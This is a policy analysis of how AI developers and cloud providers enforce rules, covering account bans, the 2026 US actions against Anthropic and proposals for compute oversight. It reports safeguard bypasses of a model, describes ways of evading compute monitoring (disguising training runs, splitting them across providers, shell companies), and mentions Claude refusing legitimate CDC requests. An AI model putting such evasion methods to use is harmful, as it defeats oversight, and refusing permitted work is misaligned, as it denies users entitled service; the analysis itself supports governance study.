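Banned users often come back. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote about a Russian influence operation it called "Stop News". OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the company closed more of the operation's accounts a year later, and that the operation was also making videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic expects the person in Bangladesh to try again as well. Hackers can also avoid opening an account. In one case, they stole a company's credentials for an AI service and used them for about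 three weeks to attack other organisations.

A ban may also take away a tool the operation hardly needs. Dark Clark's employees wrote much of the centre's published research themselves, so without ChatGPT the operators would mostly have had to write their own progress reports. The ban also means that OpenAI can no longer read those reports. Publishing the case probably did more damage to the operation than the ban, because the employees and their readers learned who was behind the centre.

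Losing access to AI models matters more to a hacker in 2026 than it did in 2024, when OpenAI judged that its models gave attackers only limited help. In most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's latest report, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. But attackers can look for a less protected model. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Closing accounts had not stopped Zhipu, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so it gave up and turned to an older Claude model and one from another American company.

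Anyone can also download models published by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba and run them without an account. If Anthropic is right that these companies trained their models on Claude's answers, a user banned from Claude can get some of its abilities from those models. The developer cannot withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. If the user runs it on rented machines, a cloud provider could still shut those machines down, but it would first have to notice what the user was running.

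A user who thinks a ban was a mistake can appeal to OpenAI or Anthropic. The company reviews its own decision, and the user may have to argue against evidence the company will not show. A hacker working for a foreign government is unlikely to appeal, but a journalist or security researcher who asked similar questions might need to.

When Anthropic sees signs that an account is reselling Claude or operating from a country Anthropic does not serve, it can first ask the holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. This check could protect a customer whom Anthropic has mistaken for someone else, but not one whose requests it has misunderstood.

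## Two US government actions against Anthropic, and the cloud companies' part in them

Anthropic closes customers' accounts, but it is also a customer of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it much of its computing power and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. The US government acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the defence secretary told every company that works for the military to stop doing business with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, reportedly after a warning from Amazon.

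### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The terms were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which AI kills without human control. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

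In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, did not want a supplier to have a veto over the military. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the designation treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while invoking the Act treated it as essential to national security.

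Anthropic had much less control than the word "veto" suggests. When it sells Claude to the public, it can read conversations and close accounts. But once a partner has installed Claude Gov on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. If the department had broken them, Anthropic would probably not have known. Even if it had found out, its main remedies would have been to complain, sue or stop supplying new models.

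### "Any commercial activity"

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving those that needed time to replace it up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted that neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's cited a legal authority (*Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, 2026).

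Taken literally, Hegseth's sentence would have cut Anthropic off from most of its computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the US military. Renting chips to Anthropic, reselling Claude and buying Anthropic's shares are all commercial activity, so each company would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic could not have replaced that much capacity quickly, and some of the other companies with large data centres, such as Oracle, also work for the military.

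The government could have stopped Anthropic this way just by making cloud companies worry about their military contracts, without ordering them to shut anything down. Judge Lin observed that the department could have enforced the ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. The cloud companies could also easily have found a contractual reason to comply. Under AWS's public terms, a government request is enough to end a contract immediately, though a customer of Anthropic's size has probably negotiated its own terms.

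The post alarmed companies with far less at stake. Several law firms told clients they might want to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company about the consequences. One partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stayed in force.

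Amazon and Microsoft, at least, did not break with Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) lists both among the 12 launch partners of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April. The project gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a new model with exceptional hacking skills, to find and repair flaws in their own software. Amazon and Microsoft's participation suggests they took the designation as a limit on military work, not as a reason to drop Anthropic altogether. However, a court had blocked the commercial ban by then, so nobody knows what they would have done if it had stayed in force.

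### What the statutes allow

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters from the department, each based on a different statute. One cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which dates from a 2010 law against tampering with military computer systems. The section defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or "otherwise subvert" it. Such systems include those used in intelligence work, in commanding forces and in weapons.

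Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from these systems and from supplying certain components for them. He cannot exclude it from other government agencies or forbid defence contractors to deal with it in their other business. He must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered.

In court, the government's lawyers read the designation far more narrowly than Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary of the case, they accepted that

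- the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular job for the department,
- military contractors could go on using Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies,
- a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately told it not to.

On that reading, a cloud company could still rent chips to Anthropic and sell Claude to civilian customers, as long as it kept Anthropic out of the military systems that the statute covers. The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized the ban on all commercial activity. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer refused to agree to an order blocking it. A cautious supplier might have given the secretary's post more weight than a lawyer's assurance in a case the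 supplier was not a party to.

The other letter cited section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This section also lets the department exclude a supplier for security reasons, but Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco over section 3252 and the two social media posts, and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, over section 4713.

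### Two courts disagree

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, because Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage and Anthropic had objected openly to a contract term.

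The government's evidence was thin. It rested on a four-page memorandum, dated three days after the posts, by Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract. The department's own regulations required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a military operation, but the government later dropped that argument. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are equally hard to inspect. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", which makes it hard to believe that he then saw Anthropic as a probable saboteur.

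The designation also took effect immediately, before Anthropic could answer the case against it. Anthropic could appeal within 30 days, but it saw the supporting documents only after it had sued. Judge Lin held that before designating a domestic company, the government must notify it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing, unless there is a specific reason for haste.

The D.C. Circuit gave the department more latitude. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department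 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority concluded that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Newsday.

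The majority's fear has some basis. A developer that objects to a particular use could train its next model to refuse it, and testers might not notice. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nobody has suggested malice, but the incident shows how a developer's safeguards can obstruct a government's work.

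But the same fear would justify excluding almost any AI supplier with opinions about how customers should use its models. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude for it both test each new model before it goes into use, and Michael did not explain in his memorandum why those tests were inadequate. Anthropic had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. A government can reasonably drop a supplier it no longer trusts, and Judge Lin left the department free to do that, but she objected to penalties that went far beyond switching suppliers.

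Both rulings can stand because the cases concern different statutes. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for defence work, but it may not enforce the wider commercial ban. For Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the result is close to what section 3252 would have required, even though Judge Lin struck down the designation under that section. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argued that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

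Contractors may still go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Microsoft seems to have been similarly cautious about European sanctions when it cut off Nayara Energy.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

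On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. The US government forced it offline three days later. The main accounts of those days are Herrera and Nolan's article and Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Both rely partly on unnamed sources, as the last column of the table shows. Times are US Eastern.

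| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between 9 and 11 June | Amazon's researchers test Fable 5 and find a weakness in its safeguards; Amazon tells Anthropic | Herrera and Nolan, who do not say where they learned this |
| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentions it on a call with White House officials about something else. They refer him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and he speaks to Bessent the same day | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon; one unnamed person told Reuters that Jassy had raised concerns |
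| Friday 12 June | Officials tell Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models, and set a 90-minute deadline | Herrera and Nolan; an unnamed person familiar with Anthropic said it had received no earlier warning |
| Friday, just after 5 p.m. | A letter arrives from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Bloomberg News obtained a copy |
| Friday, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic takes both models offline | Anthropic announced it |

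There is therefore good documentation that the order exists, but not of Amazon's role in it. Amazon has not confirmed the calls. It said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. That does not fit easily with the unnamed sources' account, in which Jassy raised the subject himself.

The call was also probably not the only cause of the order. Reuters' source said Jassy was one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that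 Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Other press accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

Amazon's researchers found the weakness by testing a product on public sale. Any skilled customer could have done the same, without being Anthropic's cloud supplier. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amazon looked at Anthropic's code or data on the machines Anthropic rents from it. Amazon's advantages were good researchers and a chief executive with access to the White House.

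### Exports without a border

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports, without making a rule for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign staff at its own US offices.

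The letter could cover those employees because US law recognises "deemed exports", which occur when a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner, even if both are in the United States. An engineer in California who shows controlled technical drawings to a Canadian colleague may need a licence. This rule meant that Anthropic could break the law by letting a foreign employee test Fable 5, or by answering a question from a foreign student in Chicago.

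Anthropic could not separate these users from Americans. A company can often use an internet address to tell roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Knowing that a business account belongs to an American company doesn't solve the problem, because the company may have foreign employees. Anthropic would have had to check the nationality of an enormous number of users in a few hours, and Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties for mistakes. Anthropic decided to disable both models for everyone. The shutdown would have covered people who used the models through Amazon's cloud as well as Anthropic's direct customers.

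Although the order restricted only foreigners, it led to Americans losing access to two American models as well. Jimmy Goodrich, an expert on technology policy at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British employees of Anthropic from doing research. Some other specialists who support export controls on advanced AI were also puzzled that the order treated allies like adversaries.

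### Is remote access an export?

Customers used Fable 5 over the internet and never received a copy of it. The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that such remote use counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's export office published opinions, never withdrawn, saying that a foreigner who uses software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, has not received an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department did not already have that power.

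Mayer Brown thinks the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology before this letter. Earlier rules had covered chips, and a January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights. By law, technology is information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about those services, but it knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis.

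The best argument for the department's position is that a working attack program produced by a model is dangerous whether or not the user also has the weights. This makes a good case for a new law, but it is less convincing as a reading of the existing rules, because the department itself had said for over a decade that remote use alone was not an export. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The letter might also raise a First Amendment problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

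This dispute matters beyond Anthropic because cloud companies make their money from remote use. If the department can treat remote use as an export, it could require licences for other AI services, starting with security tools that find flaws in software. Cloud companies would then have to know the nationality of the people using those services as well as who pays for them.

### How the models came back

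Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, according to a person familiar with the company, but the talks stalled on Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that a set of US organisations that run and protect critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5.

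As a result, the less restricted model returned first. This makes some sense. The weakness in Fable mattered because members of the public might get past its safeguards, while a power company with permission to use Mythos does not need to get past anything. The government in effect replaced a technical safeguard with a list of approved users. On the same day, another AI developer said it would release its new models first to a small group, at the government's request, and that it had disclosed the group's members to the government. So the policy was spreading to Anthropic's competitors, though that developer had not received an export order.

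Fable was on general release again by September, so the public ban lasted less than three months. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to cancel the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. The case was pending at the end of June. Once Fable returned, Legion had much less to gain from winning, and a court could end the case without deciding whether remote access is an export. If that happens, a future administration could try the same interpretation on another company.

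### Was Amazon right to call?

Amazon had conflicting interests in Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company since 2023, earned money by renting it computing power and sold its models to cloud customers. But it also developed competing models. It had more to lose than to gain from a shutdown. A few customers who lost Fable might have turned to Amazon's models, but others would have gone to OpenAI or Google. The order also threatened the value of Amazon's stake, because it came while Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. No published evidence suggests that Jassy meant to hurt a competitor.

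The reported facts mostly support the view that Amazon acted responsibly. It told Anthropic about the weakness promptly and did not publish it. Jassy went to the official leading the government's response to Mythos, and reportedly stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. There is no report that he asked for an export order. Amazon also did not restrict Anthropic's access to its data centres, although a supplier with a serious safety concern might have been tempted to do so. If Amazon had kept quiet and a criminal had then used the same weakness against a bank, people would have asked why it had not spoken up.

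A fair critic would focus on how Jassy raised the matter. Fable had been out for at most two days, so Anthropic had very little time to fix the problem before the government heard about it. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker about 90 days before they publish. Telling a government privately is less drastic than publishing, but Jassy must have known that this government and Anthropic were on bad terms. Herrera and Nolan consider that "almost certain", but leave open whether he expected such a severe response. Anthropic was not on the call, so it could not correct anything he said. A written report copied to Anthropic would have given the same warning with less risk of misunderstanding.

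### The case against the process

The government's conduct is harder to defend than Amazon's, though the government had some reason to hurry. Anthropic had said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for general release, and the argument for releasing Fable depended entirely on its safeguards working. When officials learned of a way around them, millions of people already had access. Ordering Anthropic to block China would not have solved the problem, because it already did, and Chinese developers were getting in through false accounts. Officials could also reverse a temporary shutdown later, which they could not do with a successful cyberattack.

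These points justify quick action but do not explain why the government had no clear standard. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials insisted it unlocked dangerous abilities. Anthropic was defending its product, and outsiders could not check the claim without learning the method. An independent expert could have tested several models in a day or two and reported to both sides, but neither the letter nor the published accounts mention such a test.

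Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts told Herrera and Nolan that every current model's safeguards can be bypassed in some way and that no one knows how to prevent this completely. If the government applied that standard evenly, no developer could release an advanced model. It evidently did not plan to, since The Information, citing an unnamed official, reported that other companies were unlikely to face similar restrictions. That is hard to reconcile with Jassy's reported warning that the problem concerned all the leading models.

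The earlier dispute makes the unequal treatment look worse. In February the same administration had tried to turn Anthropic's suppliers and customers against it, which Judge Lin later found was retaliation. The June order came from a different department and followed a specific technical finding, so it may have been unrelated. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and that the issue "should be easily resolved". But the government had given no reasons that an outsider could test, so Anthropic could not show whether officials were treating it more harshly than they would a competitor.

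The US government reportedly gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to deal with a weakness in a product used around the world. AWS gave Parler almost 31 hours' notice, even though AWS is a private company that owed Parler nothing beyond its contract, while the government has constitutional duties.

Politico reported that by 18 June Anthropic and the government were discussing a joint framework for judging when such a weakness is dangerous. Such a framework would also help cloud companies. An Amazon researcher who found another flaw could send it to someone equipped to test it, and the developer would have a chance to respond before a senior official decided what to do.

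## Proposals to make cloud companies check and enforce

Amazon apparently tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Heim and colleagues propose giving cloud providers ongoing duties instead, though they intend the proposal to start a debate rather than to be a finished policy. Since January 2024, US officials and lawmakers have tried several narrower versions, mostly aimed at foreign customers.

### Four roles

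Governments already rely on private companies to apply rules to their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks report suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to do similar work for AI, in four roles:

- **Securer:** the provider protects model weights, training data and algorithms from theft.
- **Record keeper:** it keeps data on who rented which hardware and for how long, so that investigators can trace a model after an accident or a crime.
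- **Verifier:** it actively checks who the customer is and whether the customer's use of the machines matches what it has declared.
- **Enforcer:** it limits or withdraws compute when a customer breaks a rule.

Only customers with enough compute to build the most capable models would face this scrutiny, and there are few of them.

Heim and colleagues consider providers' existing security good enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. Record keeping needs little new technology, because providers already keep records for billing. Verifying and enforcing would require the most change from providers.

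The proposal separates checking from enforcing. A provider that discovers a violation could report it and leave the punishment to a regulator. It could also cut off a customer based on police intelligence that it could not have gathered itself. Outside leads like this matter a great deal. Microsoft learned little from its records on Unit 8200 until journalists told it what to look for.

Before a large training run, the provider could withhold chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. If suspicions arose later, the provider could slow the job during an investigation, much as a bank holds up a suspicious payment. After a confirmed violation, it could stop the job, reduce the customer's compute, fine the customer, or close the account and report it to the authorities.

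Withholding chips before a run starts looks like the most practical of these steps. The developer has to produce a document and the provider checks that it is genuine, so nobody needs to work out what the machines are doing. A refusal then also costs the developer much less than a shutdown halfway through the run. But this works only where a government issues such approvals or accepts such notices, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would need new legal powers to make providers halt a run.

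### Who is renting?

A provider can't do any of this without knowing who its customer is. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed a solution from banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule obliges a business to verify its customers' identities and keep records about them. Egan and Heim would apply one to customers whose compute passes a threshold, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. The provider would have to

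- verify the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least 25% of it,
- obtain a general description of what the customer wants the compute for,
- watch for use that does not fit the description,
- report customers that match a government profile of high risk, such as those with unexplained funding or strong links to a country of concern,
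- keep records of the customers it accepted and refused.

The provider would get automatic warnings when a customer reached, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off the customer's access. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that had broken the scheme's rules.

These checks would probably not be much of a burden. A customer that wants thousands of scarce chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, who want to be sure of getting paid and may already ask some of the same questions. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases, because most customers are either far below the threshold or far above it.

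Banking suggests that companies can identify their customers but that compliance is hard to secure. The main US reporting law for banks went largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, but so did evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers broke their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. By 2022 US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year on preventing financial crime. Cloud providers would have far fewer customers to check, but those customers could use the same tactic.

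An obvious way to evade customer checks is to use a shell company, such as the one Anthropic accused MiniMax of setting up. Checking the beneficial owners should reveal the parent company, unless the customer submits false papers. For suspicious cases, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers copy the most thorough checks in banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer and its owners.

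Egan and Heim prefer this kind of control to a ban on Chinese cloud customers. A cloud provider knows how much compute a customer has used and can end the customer's access at any time, whereas the US government cannot recall an exported chip. They would require a licence only when an organisation on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions, wants to use large amounts of compute. They argue that a complete ban would send Chinese customers to other suppliers and leave the US government knowing less about them.

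### What is the customer running?

Workload classification means working out what sort of job a customer is running without reading the customer's code or data. A provider can start with the order, since a customer who asks for tens of thousands of accelerators with very fast connections between them probably wants to train a large model. During training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, and the machines exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer has divided the work among them. A service that answers users' questions is busier at some hours than others and constantly exchanges data with the outside world.

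Researchers have had good results with software that learns to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a test on more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre, in which the software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten AI model designs a job used. Some studies of other large computing jobs came close to that accuracy using only the machines' power consumption.

A commercial provider would probably do worse, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and at a limited range of sizes, and nobody was trying to fool them. Even 95% accuracy may be too low when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs in a year, ten of them are training runs it should report, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would catch nine or ten of those runs but also flag about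 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five out of every six alarms would be false.

Software that classifies customers' jobs is accurate enough to justify asking a customer a question, but not turning off its machines. Heim and colleagues outline roughly the following process for using it. The provider lists the hardware it offers that could train a leading model, then collects examples of different jobs on that hardware and tests its software on them. Customers who rent the hardware declare what they will use it for. If the software disagrees with the declaration, or can't decide, staff investigate.

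A developer can disguise a training run, for example by leaving chips idle, sending needless traffic to the internet or using unusual number formats. These methods waste compute, so a disguise that adds a fifth to the chip time of a $50 million run would cost about $10 million. That should deter a developer that can comply cheaply. It would do less to deter one that the law bars from renting the chips at all, because that developer can't get them by complying. Even without disguise, the patterns of chip use in training change as developers find new methods, so providers would have to keep updating their detection software.

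A cloud provider cannot tell from patterns of activity whether the developer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues see some promise in confidential computing, in which a chip runs code in a sealed area that even the provider cannot read. The chip could certify that a particular test had run without disclosing anything else, though nobody had fully proven these methods in commercial use when they wrote. Since the provider cannot see inside, this helps a regulator only if the developer has to supply the certificate.

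### How much compute?

Measuring the size of a computing job, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, is easier than identifying its type. Size is measured in operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs.

Take a developer that rents 25,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

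25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The warnings that Egan and Heim suggest would come on about day 58 and day 93. A provider that did not know how hard the chips were working could calculate only the maximum number of operations they might have done, which would pass 10²⁶ after 46 days. Heim and colleagues use a bigger example, with 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of full speed. Full speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, so the total is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁶. About 38,000 chips would have been enough to reach 10²⁶ in the same time.

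The provider's total also includes compute used for experiments and false starts, which Egan and Heim estimate can bring it to between two and four times what the final training run used. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training any single model that uses that much compute.

Suppose the developer splits the work evenly among four providers to avoid a report. Each supplies 6,250 chips for the same 116 days and counts 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. All four counts are accurate, and none triggers a report. Only someone who added them together would know that the run used 10²⁶ operations.

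The developer could instead rent all 25,000 chips from one provider for 29 days, save the partly trained model and continue at the next provider. Each provider's total would be the same, but each would see a customer working at the speed of a reportable run, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record speed as well as totals. Recording speed would not reveal the run if the developer used all four providers at the same time, because each would see only a quarter of the full speed. The remaining clue would be unusually heavy traffic between the rented machines and other companies' data centres.

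So the providers would have to pool their records, which is awkward for competitors. US antitrust law limits what they may tell each other about customers, although the agencies that enforce it have said companies can properly share cyber threat information. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. But the lists would show no match if the developer had signed up through four shell companies, so the accuracy of the count depends on the identity checks.

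Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run between providers becomes impractical if the threshold is just above the size of current models. A significantly better model usually takes about ten times as much compute as the last one, so its developer would need more than ten providers to stay under the threshold at each. Few companies have that much capacity, and training slows when the chips are far apart. This is convincing for a developer that wants to build the best model in the world, but one content to match the best model of two years earlier could split a much smaller run between two or three providers.

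Efficiency gains also make a fixed compute threshold less effective. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ two years later, and a single provider could train it without filing a report. Egan and Heim propose that the government review the threshold regularly and lower it if necessary. But a lower threshold would cover more ordinary businesses. Even an unchanged threshold would cover more of them as AI grows, since training runs were doubling in size every six to 12 months when Egan and Heim wrote. Heim and colleagues suggest adding other criteria, such as the type of training data, but providers cannot see most of these.

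Biden's order also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, the 25,000 chips in the example reach a quarter of that, so their owner could have trained a model large enough to require reporting without having to report the cluster.

### What the Constitution allows

Counting chip-hours and reading a customer's files raise very different legal problems in the United States. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examined both under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel or silence speech.

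The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, but a company that searches mainly on the government's behalf can become its agent. Lu compares AI monitoring with the rules on child sexual abuse material. US law requires online services to report such material when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. Several appeals courts have therefore held that services that choose to search are not acting for the government. By this reasoning, a law could require a cloud provider to report training runs it already knows about without making it a government agent. The law doesn't currently require providers to inspect customers' data. If it did, a court would be more likely to treat the inspection as a government search.

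Legal protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the numbers a person dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat bills and usage logs the same way, but to give encrypted training data more protection, like the content of a call. No court has settled the question for data in the cloud. Foreign customers could find it harder to object, because US courts generally deny Fourth Amendment protection to foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States.

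If classification software flags a training run, the government might still need a warrant to look at the customer's data in some parts of the country. Two appeals courts have ruled that officials need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged if no employee of the company has looked at it, and two others have disagreed.

Under the First Amendment, the government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts, such as the date and size of a training run, but not necessarily its opinions. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring providers to report models with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity, but the proposal did not settle how to identify such models. A provider that reported one would be giving the government its judgement of a product it had never examined. Lu thinks courts might apply a stricter test to such a demand.

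Lu also argues that ordering a provider to build a way around its own encryption would be compelled speech, because code can express ideas and the order would make the company contradict its promises to customers. This argument is less certain because courts distinguish code that expresses something from code that only performs a function, and the best-known test case ended without a ruling. In that case, Apple fought a 2016 order to help the FBI unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means.

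Lu advises limiting the rules to objective usage figures and transaction records. Such rules would probably survive in court but, as Lu acknowledges, they would rely on the records that are least useful for judging whether a model is dangerous.

### From a proposed rule to a rule in force

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal combined requirements from two executive orders. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump told the department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were using American cloud services. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Under the proposed rule, providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report large training runs, along with the customer's name, address, payment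 details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

The department could also have ordered a provider to restrict a foreign customer, or a whole country, but only over a pattern of malicious cyber activity. As Heim and colleagues pointed out, these measures did not let the department stop a foreign customer from training a model that might become dangerous later. The measures also did not require providers to check on American developers, who were supposed to report their own training runs to the government.

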